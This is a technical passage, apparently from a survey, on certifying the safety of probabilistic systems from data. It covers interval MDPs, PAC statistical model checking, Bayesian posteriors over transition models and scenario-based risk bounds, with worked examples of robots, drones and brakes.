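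*Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues, 2024) shows how small errors in individual intervals can add up to a much weaker overall guarantee. The paper divides a square region into 2,500 cells and builds an interval MDP with 42,391 transitions for a moving system with unknown noise. Each interval is based on 20,000 noise samples and has an error probability of one in 100 million. Over 42,391 intervals, these would add up to 0.0004. However, the paper's formula multiplies the error probability by the number of cells, the number of possible target sets and the number of pieces into which a cell may split, roughly 12 million combinations. The total error probability is about 0.12, so the certificate holds with 88% confidence. An error probability of one in 10 billion per interval would have reduced the total to about 0.001 and, by Hoeffding's formula,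 widened the intervals by about 11%.

Analysts can also spend less. Meggendorfer and colleagues list places where the usual procedure wastes budget:

- A row with two successors has only one unknown.
- In some groups of states, a policy can move around until it reaches whichever state it likes. For reachability, the exact probabilities inside such a group don't matter, and only the ways out need estimating.
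- If the robot can enter a part of the model at one point and leave it at two, a single estimate of where it leaves can replace a dozen estimates of what happens inside. (The direct 4.1% bound for the warehouse robot is an instance of this.)

On standard benchmarks, learning every transition to a given precision took 1.28 times as many samples with Hoeffding as with Clopper-Pearson. All the general improvements together, with Wilson intervals, cut the number of samples by an average factor of 1.75. The savings were much larger when the goal was a bound on one particular property. For a network-configuration protocol with a deadline, the new method needed 455 samples and the old one 61,140. Six of the nine cases improved more than tenfold. Some of these gains matter little in practice. In one wireless-network case, both methods ended with an interval about 0.91 wide on a probability, which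 is almost useless to an engineer.

### Requirements without a time limit

Computer scientists call this line of work PAC ("probably approximately correct") statistical model checking. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reported interval contains the answer. Requirements with no time limit are the difficult case, because a simulation has to stop, and a system that has circled through the same few states for an hour may leave them at the next step or never.

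Two earlier algorithms had guarantees for this case but were impractical. One needed to know how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, which is at least as hard to compute as the answer. The other collected so many samples before its first update that simulating a 12-state chain could take longer than the age of the universe. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presented the first practical algorithm for MDPs. It counts observed transitions and uses the counts to compute a lower limit on each transition's probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcome to compute a lower bound on the answer, and to the best outcome to compute an upper bound.

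They compare the two approaches on a state with two equally likely exits, one to the goal and one to a dead end. With an error tolerance of 0.1, the older algorithm needs more than a billion steps before its first update. The new one can lower its upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal from 1 to 0.68 after five samples, one of which reached the goal. After 500 samples, its interval for that probability is roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

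The algorithm alternates between simulating and recalculating, and each recalculation adds a chance of error. Ashok and colleagues therefore allot half of δ to the first recalculation, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, so the total never exceeds δ. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is about confidence sequences, which stay valid at all sample sizes at once.

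To decide that a simulation is stuck for good, the algorithm uses a known minimum p_min, as Akshay and colleagues do. The chance of overlooking a way out in n visits is at most (1 − p_min)^n, and to push it below the share of the budget δ′, the algorithm waits for

n ≥ ln(δ′) / ln(1 − p_min)

visits to every state-action pair in the loop. For the 1,450-transition budget above, that means about 1,200 visits per pair if p_min is 0.01, and about 12 million if it is one in a million. The limit also bounds the size of the graph, since no row can have more than 1/p_min successors, and that is how the algorithm knows how many ways to split δ before it has seen all the transitions. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe a shortcut for finding a row's successors: once the lower limits of the observed ones add up to more than 1 − p_min, no room is left for another.

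Ashok and colleagues consider p_min a light assumption. For a model written in a modelling language, a program can read the limit from the source text, and chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates. A physical robot has no source text, so whoever supplies p_min is adding knowledge that isn't in the log, as a Bayesian does with a prior. Unlike a prior, p_min excludes some models without weighting the rest, so a sceptic has only one number to dispute. If that number is too high, the guarantee may fail completely, while a somewhat wrong prior might only shift the answer.

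Their experiments show how much the outside knowledge helps. They ran 16 benchmarks for 30 minutes each. Given only p_min, the algorithm narrowed the answer to an interval of width below 0.1 on six of them and made no progress on five. When it was also given the number of successors of each action, all 16 intervals were narrower than 0.1.

Later work addressed more kinds of questions. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, extended the guarantee to long-run average reward and to continuous-time systems, again with p_min as the only prior knowledge of the model. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, start from an interval MDP learned from data and ask which changed actions would have prevented a bad outcome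 under every model in the set, for example whether a different dose would have saved a patient with sepsis.

### Causes that several transitions share

Separate intervals ignore that many transitions may have a common cause. In an example by Schnitzer and colleagues, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance that a command gets through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the channels' unknown reliabilities and v₁ and v₂ are known weights. An ordinary interval MDP estimates this chance separately for each position, so it allows the channels to be good at one position and bad at the next.

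Their method starts from the same intervals. An interval from l to u at some position implies l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u, which defines a strip in the plane of possible (θ₁, θ₂). The strips from all positions overlap in a polygon. If all the intervals are correct, the true pair lies in that polygon, so intersecting the strips uses no more of the error budget.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the probability at one position depends only on the first channel and has an interval of 0.80 to 0.90, while the probability at another depends only on the second channel and has an interval of 0.60 to 0.80. At a third position, which the rover has hardly visited, both channels have equal weight and the interval is 0.30 to 1.00. The third probability is the average of the first two, so their intervals narrow its range to between 0.70 and 0.85. The same calculation gives a range for a position the rover has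 never visited.

Finding the worst case over the polygon is NP-hard in general, because the same pair of reliabilities must apply everywhere. Suilen and colleagues call a set "rectangular" if the transition probabilities for each state-action pair can be chosen independently of the others, a property that standard value iteration relies on. So Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge the set until it is rectangular. In the version they consider the best compromise, they use the polygon to compute the smallest and largest possible value of each formula in the model, then solve an ordinary interval MDP with those tighter intervals. The guarantee still holds because the enlarged set contains every model in the polygon.

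The test used 99.9% confidence and 100,000 simulated runs per benchmark. The table gives certified lower and upper bounds on the value of the policy that is optimal in the true model. That value is a probability in the first two rows and an expected reward or cost in the others. The baseline already pools the counts of transitions with identical formulas.

| Benchmark (size) | Baseline intervals | Intervals tightened through shared parameters |
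|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (50, 10) | 0.67 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Mars rover (50, 50) | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Betting game (150) | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Glider (106, 99) | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76 |
| Parallel betting (20) | 13 to 110 | no result within two hours |

The most striking result is in the rover row, where the baseline could not rule out that the policy always fails, while the new method used the same data to certify a success probability of at least 0.488. The new method took 115 seconds there, compared with 92 for the baseline. The extra computing became prohibitive in the last row, where the model contains 185,209 different formulas and each needs its own optimisation.

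All of this depends on the formulas being correct. If the two channels interfere with each other in a way the formula leaves out, the polygon may be reassuringly small and still exclude the true values. Schnitzer and colleagues offer a partial check. If the formulas are correct, the strips have no point in common with probability at most δ, so an empty polygon is evidence against the formulas, and the analyst can go back to the plain intervals. A non-empty polygon doesn't show that the formulas are correct.

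### The objection about the log in hand

The standard complaint is that δ describes how a rule performs over many data sets, while the inspector wants to know about the one log they have. In the previous section's factory example, a rule with good coverage was wrong for two out of three clean logs.

A frequentist can answer that the repetitions may be tests of different products, as in a test laboratory, provided the count includes the products the inspector rejected. A frequentist can also point out that anyone can check coverage. For a single transition, Budde and colleagues compute it directly from the binomial distribution for each value of p. To check that a credible bound is right 95% of the time in practice, one would have to know how often each kind of system turns up.

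Neither reply says anything about the clean log on the desk. A third one does, up to a point. Whatever the make-up of the factory, the bound is false in at most a share δ of all tests, so it is both false and based on a clean log in at most that share. Dividing by the frequency of clean logs gives

P( bound false | clean log ) ≤ δ / P( clean log ).

In the factory, 2.7% of logs were clean. At δ = 5%, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the inequality rules nothing out, which is how two out of three could be wrong. At δ = 0.01%, the right-hand side falls to 0.37%, but the bound from a clean log rises from 0.299% to 0.92%. The inspector doesn't need a prior for this, only the rate of clean logs, which an inspector with enough past tests can estimate.

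The argument works only for broad classes of logs, such as "no failures". Any exact table of counts from a large model is so improbable that the inequality gives no useful bound. The argument also doesn't help someone testing the first system of its kind, who has no past logs to count.

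## The case for a posterior over models

A warehouse manager with one robot and one log has to decide whether the robot may work next to the stairwell. She wants the probability that this robot is safe, given the log and what her engineers already know. Bayesians argue that a posterior can give her that probability and a confidence set can't, because the set's 95% describes the rule used to construct it, not her robot.

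She also needs the probability of a fall to weigh the price of a guard rail against the damage it would prevent, but a confidence bound gives only an upper limit on that probability.

Confidence-set methods can use outside knowledge only as hard limits, such as a list of possible transitions or a minimum probability. An engineer may also know that the robot has the same wheels as last year's version and so probably tips over about as often. This knowledge makes some transition models more likely without ruling any out, so it can be included in a prior but not in a confidence set.

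### From counts to a distribution of failure probabilities

The usual prior for one row of the transition table is the Dirichlet distribution. For a row with b possible successors, its density is proportional to

θ₁^(α₁ − 1) · θ₂^(α₂ − 1) · … · θ_b^(α_b − 1),

where the analyst chooses the positive numbers α₁ to α_b. The probability of the observed counts is proportional to θ₁^k₁ · θ₂^k₂ · … · θ_b^k_b. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with α₁ + k₁ in place of α₁ and so on. The α values therefore act like observations made before the test began. Setting them all to 1 gives the uniform prior. With two successors, the Dirichlet distribution is the Beta distribution.

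The probability of the log splits into one factor per row, so if the rows have independent priors, the analyst can update each row separately. For the slow-driving robot with uniform priors, the chance q of drifting to the edge has the posterior Beta(101, 401), and the chance r of tipping over while reversing has Beta(11, 91). The failure probability then follows by sampling whole models:

1. Draw one value of q and one value of r from their posteriors.
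2. Compute f(θ) = qr / (1 − q(1 − r)) for this pair.
3. Repeat many thousands of times and sort the results.

The results average 2.6%, and 95% of them lie below the credible bound, which is just over 4%. The certificate from the confidence set was 5.2% for the same log. The credible bound is lower because sampled models seldom combine a bad q with a bad r. It is about as tight as the 4.1% that came directly from the 410 runs. Like the transition counts, the posterior for r also applies to a robot that drives fast.

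Suppose that last year's robot tipped over in 8 of 100 reversals. An engineer who considers the two robots interchangeable adds 8 and 92 to the two parameters for r, and the credible bound falls to 3.3%. An engineer who thinks the old data should get half weight adds 4 and 46 and gets 3.6%. A frequentist can also pool the two logs, but only by assuming that r is exactly the same for both robots. The Bayesian can choose how much weight to give the old data, but someone must justify that choice.

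### The region where the requirement holds

This procedure solves a new model for every draw, which is slow if the model is large. Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2016), in *Data-efficient Bayesian verification of parametric Markov chains*, start from the requirement instead. A parametric Markov chain is a model without choices whose transition probabilities are formulas in a few unknown parameters. They use the model checker PRISM to find every parameter value for which the chain meets the requirement, and they call the result the feasible set. Then they compute how much of the posterior lies inside it:

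P( requirement holds | D ) = ∫ p(θ | D) dθ, taken over the feasible set.

The warehouse robot falls in at most 5% of runs exactly when r ≤ 0.0526 · (1 − q)/q. About 99% of the posterior lies in the region of (q, r) values that satisfy this inequality. If the limit is 3% instead, about 70% of the posterior lies in the corresponding region.

They can also handle parameters that several transitions share, provided the formulas are linear with non-negative coefficients that add up to at most 1. For example, the Mars rover's commands get through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The method adds hidden states to the model, as if each command first picked a channel at random with the known weights v₁ and v₂, then succeeded or failed on that channel. Because the log records only whether the command arrived, the method fills in the missing channel choices at random, using probabilities implied by the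 data, and updates the counts as if the log had been complete. Repeating this many times produces a set of sampled parameters that represents the posterior.

Polgreen and colleagues tested their method on a four-state chain that meets its requirement exactly when one unknown probability θ exceeds 0.5. They simulated systems with θ between 0.3 and 0.7 and recorded from 100 to 200,000 transitions in runs of 10 or 100 steps. They compared their method with statistical model checking, which classifies each run as a success or a violation and ignores the individual transitions. They scored both by mean squared error against the correct output, which is 1 when the requirement holds and 0 when it doesn't.

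Polgreen and colleagues report that their method needed a tenth as much data as the rival method. Above 2,000 transitions, its error was smaller than that of the numerical integration, while the rival's error was not that small even with 200,000 transitions. At θ = 0.5 both methods did equally badly. This is unavoidable because, with θ on the boundary, about half of the posterior falls on each side.

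Statistical model checking gets at most one data point from each run, and none if the run stops before the outcome is settled. Its squared error was 50% lower overall with 100-step runs than with 10-step runs, while the transition-counting method did about equally well with both.

Very little of this counts in favour of priors, since Polgreen and colleagues gave both methods a uniform prior and computed a posterior for each. The tenfold saving comes from counting transitions within a known model, and a confidence set built from the same counts should share much of it. They also point out that the saving would shrink in a large chain where a run must take many steps to reach an uncertain transition.

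Priors matter more when the data do not reduce to counts. Molyneux, Wijesuriya and Abate (2019), in *Bayesian Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks*, use the same three steps for chemical systems in which an instrument takes noisy readings at a few points in time. The individual reactions cannot be observed, and the probability of the readings has no workable formula. They draw reaction rates from a uniform prior, simulate the system with them, and keep the rates if the simulated readings come within a tolerance of the real ones. The rates they keep approximate the posterior, and the approximation improves as the tolerance shrinks. They accept the resulting probability that the requirement holds as an answer if it is near 0 or 1, and otherwise advise collecting more data or proposing a different model.

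### Choosing which tests to run

A posterior also shows where more data would help. The robot's log contains 500 departures but only 100 reversals, and about seven-eighths of the spread in the log odds of falling comes from uncertainty about r. To get a firmer answer about slow driving, a tester should therefore drive the robot fast for a while, because fast runs reach the edge more often and produce more reversals.

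Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, automate this kind of choice for systems with actions. Let C be the current posterior probability that the requirement holds. For a candidate strategy, they work out the counts that the current posterior leads them to expect, add these to the Dirichlet parameters and recompute the probability, which gives C_pred. The predicted gain is

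|0.5 − C_pred| − |0.5 − C|,

so a strategy scores well if it should push the probability towards 0 or 1. Finding the best sequence of actions is intractable, because the value of each test depends on the results of earlier ones. They restrict themselves to strategies that always pick the same action in the same state, evaluate every one of them, run the best and update the posterior before choosing again.

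On a small model whose requirement holds for θ between 0.369 and 0.75, they compared these chosen strategies with a random fixed strategy and with random actions. The chosen strategies gave smaller errors and reached the right answer sooner, except when θ was close to 0.369, where a few unusual observations can shift a narrow posterior from one side of the boundary to the other. They also ran models of up to 1,000 states and found that how well the method scales depends on the number of actions, as one would expect if it has to evaluate every strategy.

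The scoring rule does not account for the possibility that a test will overturn a mistaken early impression. It adds expected counts, which have the same proportions as the current posterior mean, so this narrows the posterior without moving its mean.

### Simulating an uncertain model

Sometimes engineers know the model but simulate it because it is too large to solve. Bayesian statistical model checking treats each simulated run as a coin toss with an unknown chance of success. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) uses it to decide whether a system meets a requirement with more than a given probability. With a uniform prior, s successes and u failures give the posterior Beta(s + 1, u + 1). Simulation can stop as soon as enough of this posterior lies on one side of the required probability. Being 95%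 sure that the success rate is at least 99% takes 298 runs without a failure, one fewer than under the exact frequentist rule. On a fault-tolerant fuel control system, the paper reports faster verification than with the best existing statistical techniques.

All of that uncertainty comes from the computer's random draws. *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (Belzner and Gabor, 2017) adds uncertainty about the model itself. Its algorithm, BV, draws a new θ from the posterior before every simulated run. The share of successful runs then approaches 1 minus the posterior-average failure probability, which Belzner and Gabor call subjective satisfaction.

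In the test, an agent follows a plan of ten moves across a 10-by-10 grid with randomly placed obstacles. Each move has an unknown probability of going in the opposite direction, which the agent must infer from only ten observed moves. A plan is acceptable if it hits fewer than three obstacles in at least 90% of executions. With the required confidence set to 95%, BV kept both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances within 5%. A variant that simulated a single model, treating the observed failure rate as the true rate, accepted too many bad plans. If moves fail 10% of the time, for example, ten observed moves contain no failure in 35% of cases, and the variant then simulates a world where moves never fail.

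Belzner and Gabor describe their error bounds as independent of the number of observations. This is true of the simulation error, because more runs bring the estimate as close as desired to the posterior average. But the bounds don't guarantee that at most 5% of accepted plans are bad. Suppose the posterior gives 80% to models in which a plan always succeeds and 20% to models in which it succeeds 55% of the time. The average is 91%, so BV accepts the plan, even though it has a 20% chance of violating the requirement. The 5% limit held in the grid world, but there the true failure rates came from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior, which is the most favourable case for a Bayesian. Belzner and Gabor suspect "an intimate connection to the choice of prior".

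### Knowledge about the whole system

Bayesian methods need priors, but engineers who know a machine well may still not know what value to give a single transition in a model of it. In *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, Gerasimou and Zhao (2026) ask them about the whole system instead. Their tool, EPIK, derives priors for the transitions from observations such as overall success rates and completion times.

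Their example is a fruit-picking robot. From 200 earlier missions, experts know that about 80% succeed and that a mission takes 4.75 seconds on average, but nobody recorded the energy use. The tool works in three stages:

1. A model checker derives formulas that express the success rate, the time and the energy in terms of the unknown transition probabilities.
2. A search program tries different Beta priors for those probabilities and keeps the ones whose implied success rates and times come closest to the experts' distributions. It usually keeps several, because a better match on one property can mean a worse match on the other.
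3. The surviving priors give a distribution for the energy use.

Each property becomes a distribution whose strength reflects the evidence behind it. A prior guess p₀ worth n₀ observations, combined with k occurrences in n new trials, gives the posterior mean

n₀/(n₀ + n) · p₀ + n/(n₀ + n) · k/n.

A strength of 200 therefore gives the old missions the same weight as 200 new ones.

In a controlled test where the only unknown was the probability that the robot retries after a failed pick, the tool's average estimates came within 0.004 of the true values, 4.584 for time and 2.755 for energy. With two or three unknowns, the total mismatch with the experts' distributions, which Gerasimou and Zhao measure by the information lost in the approximation, rose from 0.08 to about 0.27. When they gave the tool contradictory expert opinions, the mismatch grew and the search became unstable, so the tool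 can warn its users of a conflict. They obtained similar results for a currency-trading system.

The priors it found for the retry probability carry modest weight. Three that Gerasimou and Zhao display have parameters that add up to between about 10 and 14, so each counts as much as 10 to 14 observed retry decisions, although the experts' knowledge came from 200 missions. The weight is lower because an overall success rate is only indirect evidence about one step. The means of the three priors range from 0.77 to 0.85, since different transition probabilities can produce the same overall behaviour.

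EPIK only builds priors. An engineer still has to update them with transition counts once the robot is running, and if those counts include the 200 missions, the same evidence is counted twice. Gerasimou and Zhao acknowledge that EPIK's predictions are sound only if the experts and the structure of the model are right. The test could not check this, because it took its true values from the same model that EPIK used.

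### The error of the mean model

An engineer who has computed a posterior can put the posterior mean of every transition probability into one MDP and solve that. This mean model takes little compute, but its failure probability generally differs from the posterior average. In the running example, the chance of surviving another thousand runs was 37% under the mean model, but the posterior average was 50%.

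The discrepancy can also go the dangerous way. Suppose an accident requires the same fault to occur twice, for instance in two identical brakes that each fail with probability p. Given p, the brakes fail independently, so the accident has probability p². A thousand brake tests without a failure and a uniform prior give p the posterior mean 1/1002. The mean model squares this number. The posterior average of p² is

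E[p²] = 2 / (1002 · 1003),

almost exactly twice as large. The mean model halves the risk.

| Event | Mean model | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in one run | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 1,002 |
| The same fault occurs twice | 1 in 1,004,004 | 1 in 502,503 |
| At least one failure in 1,000 runs | 63% | 50% |

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, and the mean model leaves out the variance. If the first brake fails, that is evidence that p is high, so the second is more likely to fail too. The mean model doesn't account for this evidence. For an accident that needs the same fault three times, it underestimates the probability by a factor of almost six. But if the two brakes come from different makers and have independent posteriors, the error disappears, because the average of the product is then the product of the averages.

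The mean model gives exactly the posterior average if no run can visit the same row of the transition table twice and the rows have independent posteriors. The warehouse robot breaks the first condition whenever it returns to the dock, but the effect is so small that both calculations give 2.644%. The mean model's error also shrinks with more data. If the brake had failed 100 times in 100,000 tests, the mean model would understate the probability of the double fault by only about 1%. But safety cases tend to rely on logs with few or no failures, where the posterior is wide relative to its mean and the error is large.

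Even when the mean model gets the average right, it contains no information about how uncertain that average is. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) presents a method that computes an interval for each parameter instead of a single value and passes the intervals to a model checker. Sampling from the posterior also keeps the uncertainty. For the double fault, each sampled p gives one value of p², and 95% of these values lie below about 1 in 112,000, which is nine times the mean model's figure.

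## Guarantees averaged over a population of environments

The failure probability of a drone that carries parcels across a mountain valley changes daily with the wind. The drone's policy might fail in one flight out of a thousand on a calm day and one out of ten on a stormy day. A brake, by contrast, has a single failure probability, which enough testing would reveal.

Researchers model this situation as an uncertain parametric MDP. Its transition probabilities are formulas in some parameters, as in a parametric Markov chain. For the drone, the wind speed determines the chance that a gust moves it one cell sideways. "Uncertain" means that the parameters have a probability distribution, and each draw from it represents one day. The drawn parameters determine the list θ, which determines the failure probability f(θ) of any given policy. The violation risk is the probability that f(θ) > ε on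 a random day.

A posterior and a population distribution are both distributions over θ, so they are easy to confuse. The posterior for a brake describes what an engineer knows, and it narrows as tests accumulate. The distribution of the wind describes how wind varies in the valley, so even a century of perfect measurements would not narrow it. It can be checked against weather station records.

The methods don't require a description of this distribution, only independent draws from it. This requirement is easy to violate. A hundred consecutive days starting in July, for example, provide much less information than a hundred independent draws, because neighbouring days have similar weather and none of the days is in winter.

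### From good days to a risk bound

Suppose the company fixes a policy, picks N days at random and finds that f(θ) ≤ ε on every one of them. (Assume for now that it can compute f(θ) exactly for each day.) Let β be the error allowed for an unlucky choice of days. The calculation for the thousand clean runs, with days in place of runs, gives the bound

ν = 1 − β^(1/N),

which holds with confidence 1 − β. For N = 100 and β = 0.05, ν is 2.95%.

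The company can also set ε after sampling, at the highest failure probability in the sample, and the formula still holds. If the sample includes any of the worst 2.95% of all days, ε is at least that day's failure probability, so no more than 2.95% of days can exceed it. The probability that the 100 sampled days include none of these worst days is 0.9705^100, or about 5%.

Optimisation theorists call this the scenario approach. Each sampled day is a scenario, and the optimisation finds the smallest ε such that f(θ) ≤ ε in every scenario. The numbers of states and parameters don't appear in the formula, because the argument uses only one number, f(θ), from each day.

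Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs*, applied the approach to models in which one parameter affects many states. Guarding against every parameter value in such a model is NP-hard, so they sampled values instead. They report that a few thousand samples gave good bounds on a large set of benchmarks. Their drone model had 2,500 random parameters. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, revised the method and corrected a technical error in the earlier paper.

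Their drone has 900 parameters and about 10,000 states, and a day counts as good if the drone can reach its target safely with probability at least 90%. They drew 5,000 weather conditions from each of three distributions. When all wind directions were equally likely, at least 90.6% of days were good, with 99.99% confidence. This lower bound was 77.0% when wind towards the north was twice as likely as in other directions, and 76.8% when wind towards the west was twice as likely. The whole procedure took 9.5 minutes per run.

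They also tested standard models of network protocols and circuits. The table shows results from 25,000 samples, again at 99.99% confidence.

| Benchmark | States | Share that meets the requirement, at least | Share that violates it, at least | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus (2,2) | 272 | 29.0% | 67.6% | 3.4% |
| Retransmission (16,5) | 1,304 | 28.4% | 68.2% | 3.3% |
| NAND (25,5) | 865,592 | 20.6% | 76.3% | 3.0% |
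| Crowds (15,7) | 8,364,409 | 42.0% | 54.4% | 3.6% |

The undecided share is about the same for 272 states as for eight million, as the theory predicts, but larger models take longer to solve. The NAND model needed 157 seconds per 1,000 samples, compared with half a second for the consensus protocol. Raising the confidence level weakens the guarantee only slightly. For a smaller NAND model, going from 90% to 99.99% lowered the bound on the violating share from 73.6% to 73.3%.

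Badings and colleagues assumed that all parameter values in these benchmarks were equally likely, so the 42% for the Crowds protocol is a share of the parameter space. It can be read as a share of real networks only if real networks are spread evenly over that space.

If the engineer sets ε at the worst value in the sample, a larger sample also tends to raise ε, because it is likely to contain a more extreme value. On the retransmission protocol, going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples cut the violation risk from 0.46% to 0.05% at 99% confidence, but the thresholds were higher on average over ten thousand repetitions of each case. The company therefore gets a guarantee that covers more of its days, but with a looser threshold.

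### Days that break the bound

With a large sample, some days will usually exceed the ε that the company wants to promise. If ε is fixed in advance and k of N days exceed it, the exact binomial rule applies to days as it did to runs. The bound ν is the solution of

Σ C(N, i) · ν^i · (1 − ν)^(N − i) = β, with i running from 0 to k.

The same equation holds if the engineer decides beforehand to discard the k worst days and sets ε to the worst value among the rest. This lowers ε but raises the risk. Choosing k after seeing the results requires a further correction.

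Badings and colleagues use β/N on the right-hand side instead of β, which pays for not knowing k in advance. For a fixed ε this precaution isn't necessary, since the number of bad days then simply follows a binomial distribution. It roughly doubles the bound in small samples:

| Bad days among 100 | ν from the exact rule (β = 0.05) | ν with β/N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 9.6% |
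| 5 | 10.2% | 16.4% |

### A policy for each day or one policy for most days

The drone figures above do not mean that some policy works on 90.6% of days. They mean that on 90.6% of days some policy works, and it may be a different one each time. In symbols, Badings and colleagues bound the first of these two quantities:

- P( there is a policy with f(θ) ≤ ε )
- P( f(θ) ≤ ε ) for one policy chosen in advance

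The first probability can never be smaller than the second, and it can be much larger. Suppose the valley has a left and a right route. On half of all days the wind makes the left route fatal, and on the other half it makes the right one fatal. Every day has a safe route, so the first probability is 100%. But a pilot who can't tell which kind of day it is will crash on half of all days if she always flies left. If she tosses a coin, she has a 50% chance of crashing on any given day.

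Badings and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator observes the parameters and then computes a policy for them. In their drone experiment, this means knowing all 900 parameters before take-off. Their guarantee suits a buyer who wants to know whether the drone is physically capable of the job in a particular valley. An operator with one autopilot and a rough weather forecast needs a bound on the probability that this autopilot will do the job when the parameters are unknown.

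The scenario approach can provide a guarantee for the operator's own policy, because the proof works for any rule that assigns one number to each day. For that number, she uses her policy's failure probability instead of the lowest one any policy could achieve. She must choose the policy before drawing the days used for the certificate. In their work on unseen environments, Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 600 environments for most benchmarks, trained the policy on half of them and computed the guarantee on the other half.

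### Environments known only from runs

So far we have assumed that f(θ) is known exactly for every sampled day. In practice the company can fly the drone only a finite number of times each day and learn an interval MDP from the counts, as for a single warehouse. Each interval MDP gives a worst-case bound on f(θ) but has a small chance δ of not containing the true model.

Requiring all the interval models to be right would not have given Schnitzer and colleagues the 99% overall confidence they wanted. They used 300 environments with δ = 0.0001, so all 300 models are right with probability 0.9999^300, or 97.0%, before accounting for the choice of environments.

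Their theorem therefore allows a few interval models to be wrong. Let ε be the highest of the 300 worst-case bounds. If at most m models are wrong, then at most m of the sampled environments can really have a failure probability above ε. So ε is at least as cautious as a bound that an engineer would get by knowing every environment exactly and discarding the m worst. The violation risk is then at most ν, with confidence 1 − β, where ν solves

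Σ C(N, i) · ν^i · (1 − ν)^(N − i) = β − P(more than m models are wrong), where i runs from 0 to m.

The left side is the error from the choice of environments, and the last term is the error from the runs inside them. Both come out of the same budget β. With N = 300 and β = 1%, the formula gives:

| Wrong models allowed (m) | Chance that more are wrong | Left for the choice of environments | Risk bound ν |
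|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | nothing | none |
| 1 | 0.044% | 0.956% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.0004% | 0.9996% | 2.8% |

The drone's risk bound of 2.7%, mentioned earlier, is close to the value for m = 2. If Schnitzer and colleagues had known all 300 environments exactly, the bound would have been 1.5%.

The runs also affect ε, because uncertain transition probabilities make each worst-case bound more pessimistic. With up to a million runs per environment, this effect was small. The drone's success probability in the worst sampled environment was 71.1%, and the certificate guaranteed 71.0%. For a semi-autonomous vehicle, the figures were 78.5% and 77.7%.

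A shorter argument gives a lower risk bound if the engineer tests every environment in the same way, with the same number of runs. She can treat the worst-case bound as the quantity that varies between environments. With confidence 1 − β, at most a share 1 − β^(1/N) of new environments would get a worst-case bound above ε if she tested them too. A new environment with f(θ) > ε either belongs to this share or has a worst-case bound below its true failure probability, which happens with probability at most δ. Hence

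ν = 1 − β^(1/N) + δ.

For the drone this is 1.52% plus 0.01%. The second layer of uncertainty then adds almost nothing to the risk, but it requires extra runs to keep ε low.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the bound on 1,000 fresh environments for each benchmark. In the five benchmarks with 300 verification environments, 0.2% to 0.5% of the fresh environments violated the bound. This is about the expected rate, since on average 1/301 of the population, or 0.33%, is worse than the worst of 300 draws. The certified violation rate has to be several times larger because it must also hold when the 300 sampled environments happen to be unusually mild.

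Discarding outliers also worked. For the drone, leaving out the 5 worst environments raised the risk bound to 5.2%, and the measured risk was 2.3%. With the 10 worst left out, the bound was 7.5% and the measured risk was 5.7%.

### Performance bounds without a transition model

The population argument works with any trustworthy bound for each environment, not only one from an interval MDP. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) compute the bound directly from rollouts, which are complete runs of the policy. Multi-task reinforcement learning trains a single policy for many tasks, each of which is an entire environment and may have its own goal. For tasks that end in success or failure, they count the successes and apply the exact binomial rule. For tasks with a numerical score, they use an inequality that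 accounts for the observed spread of the scores. They then use a theorem much like the one above to combine the bounds for all tasks.

This makes certificates possible for systems whose transitions can't be counted in a table. Two of their test systems are simulated walking robots, Cheetah and Walker, whose mass and size vary between tasks. In another, the agent must visit some coloured zones and avoid others, following instructions written as logical formulas. They used an error of 0.0001 per task and an overall confidence of 99%, and compared the certificates with the results of ten million runs per environment. The certificates were all valid and close to the measured performance, especially at the cautious end.

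They also compared their method with the interval-MDP approach on a grid where the agent has to cross one of two slippery bridges. With the same tasks and runs, the rollout bounds were tighter. On a larger grid the interval-MDP bounds became much looser, because the error budget had to cover more transitions. The rollout bounds, which have only one unknown per task, hardly changed.

One weakness of the new theorem is that it divides the overall error by the number of tasks plus one, for much the same reason that Badings and colleagues divide theirs by N. With 250 tasks that all meet the required performance, the formula certifies a risk of at most 5.9% at 99% confidence. Adding the two errors, as in the shorter argument above, would give 1.8%.

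Leaving out the model has other drawbacks. Rollouts of one policy are not direct evidence about another, whereas transition counts can be reused to evaluate new policies. For requirements without a time limit, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues also assume that the score of an unfinished run is never higher than its final score. "Reaches the shelf without falling" satisfies this if an unfinished run counts as a failure. "Never falls, however long it operates" does not allow a useful bound, because a run with no falls in its first million steps may still have one later.

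If the company wants ε = 0.3% at each site with an error probability of 0.0001, it needs 3,066 runs without a failure at each one. For 100 sites, that is about 307,000 runs without a failure, after which the company can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 3% of sites have a failure rate above 0.3%.
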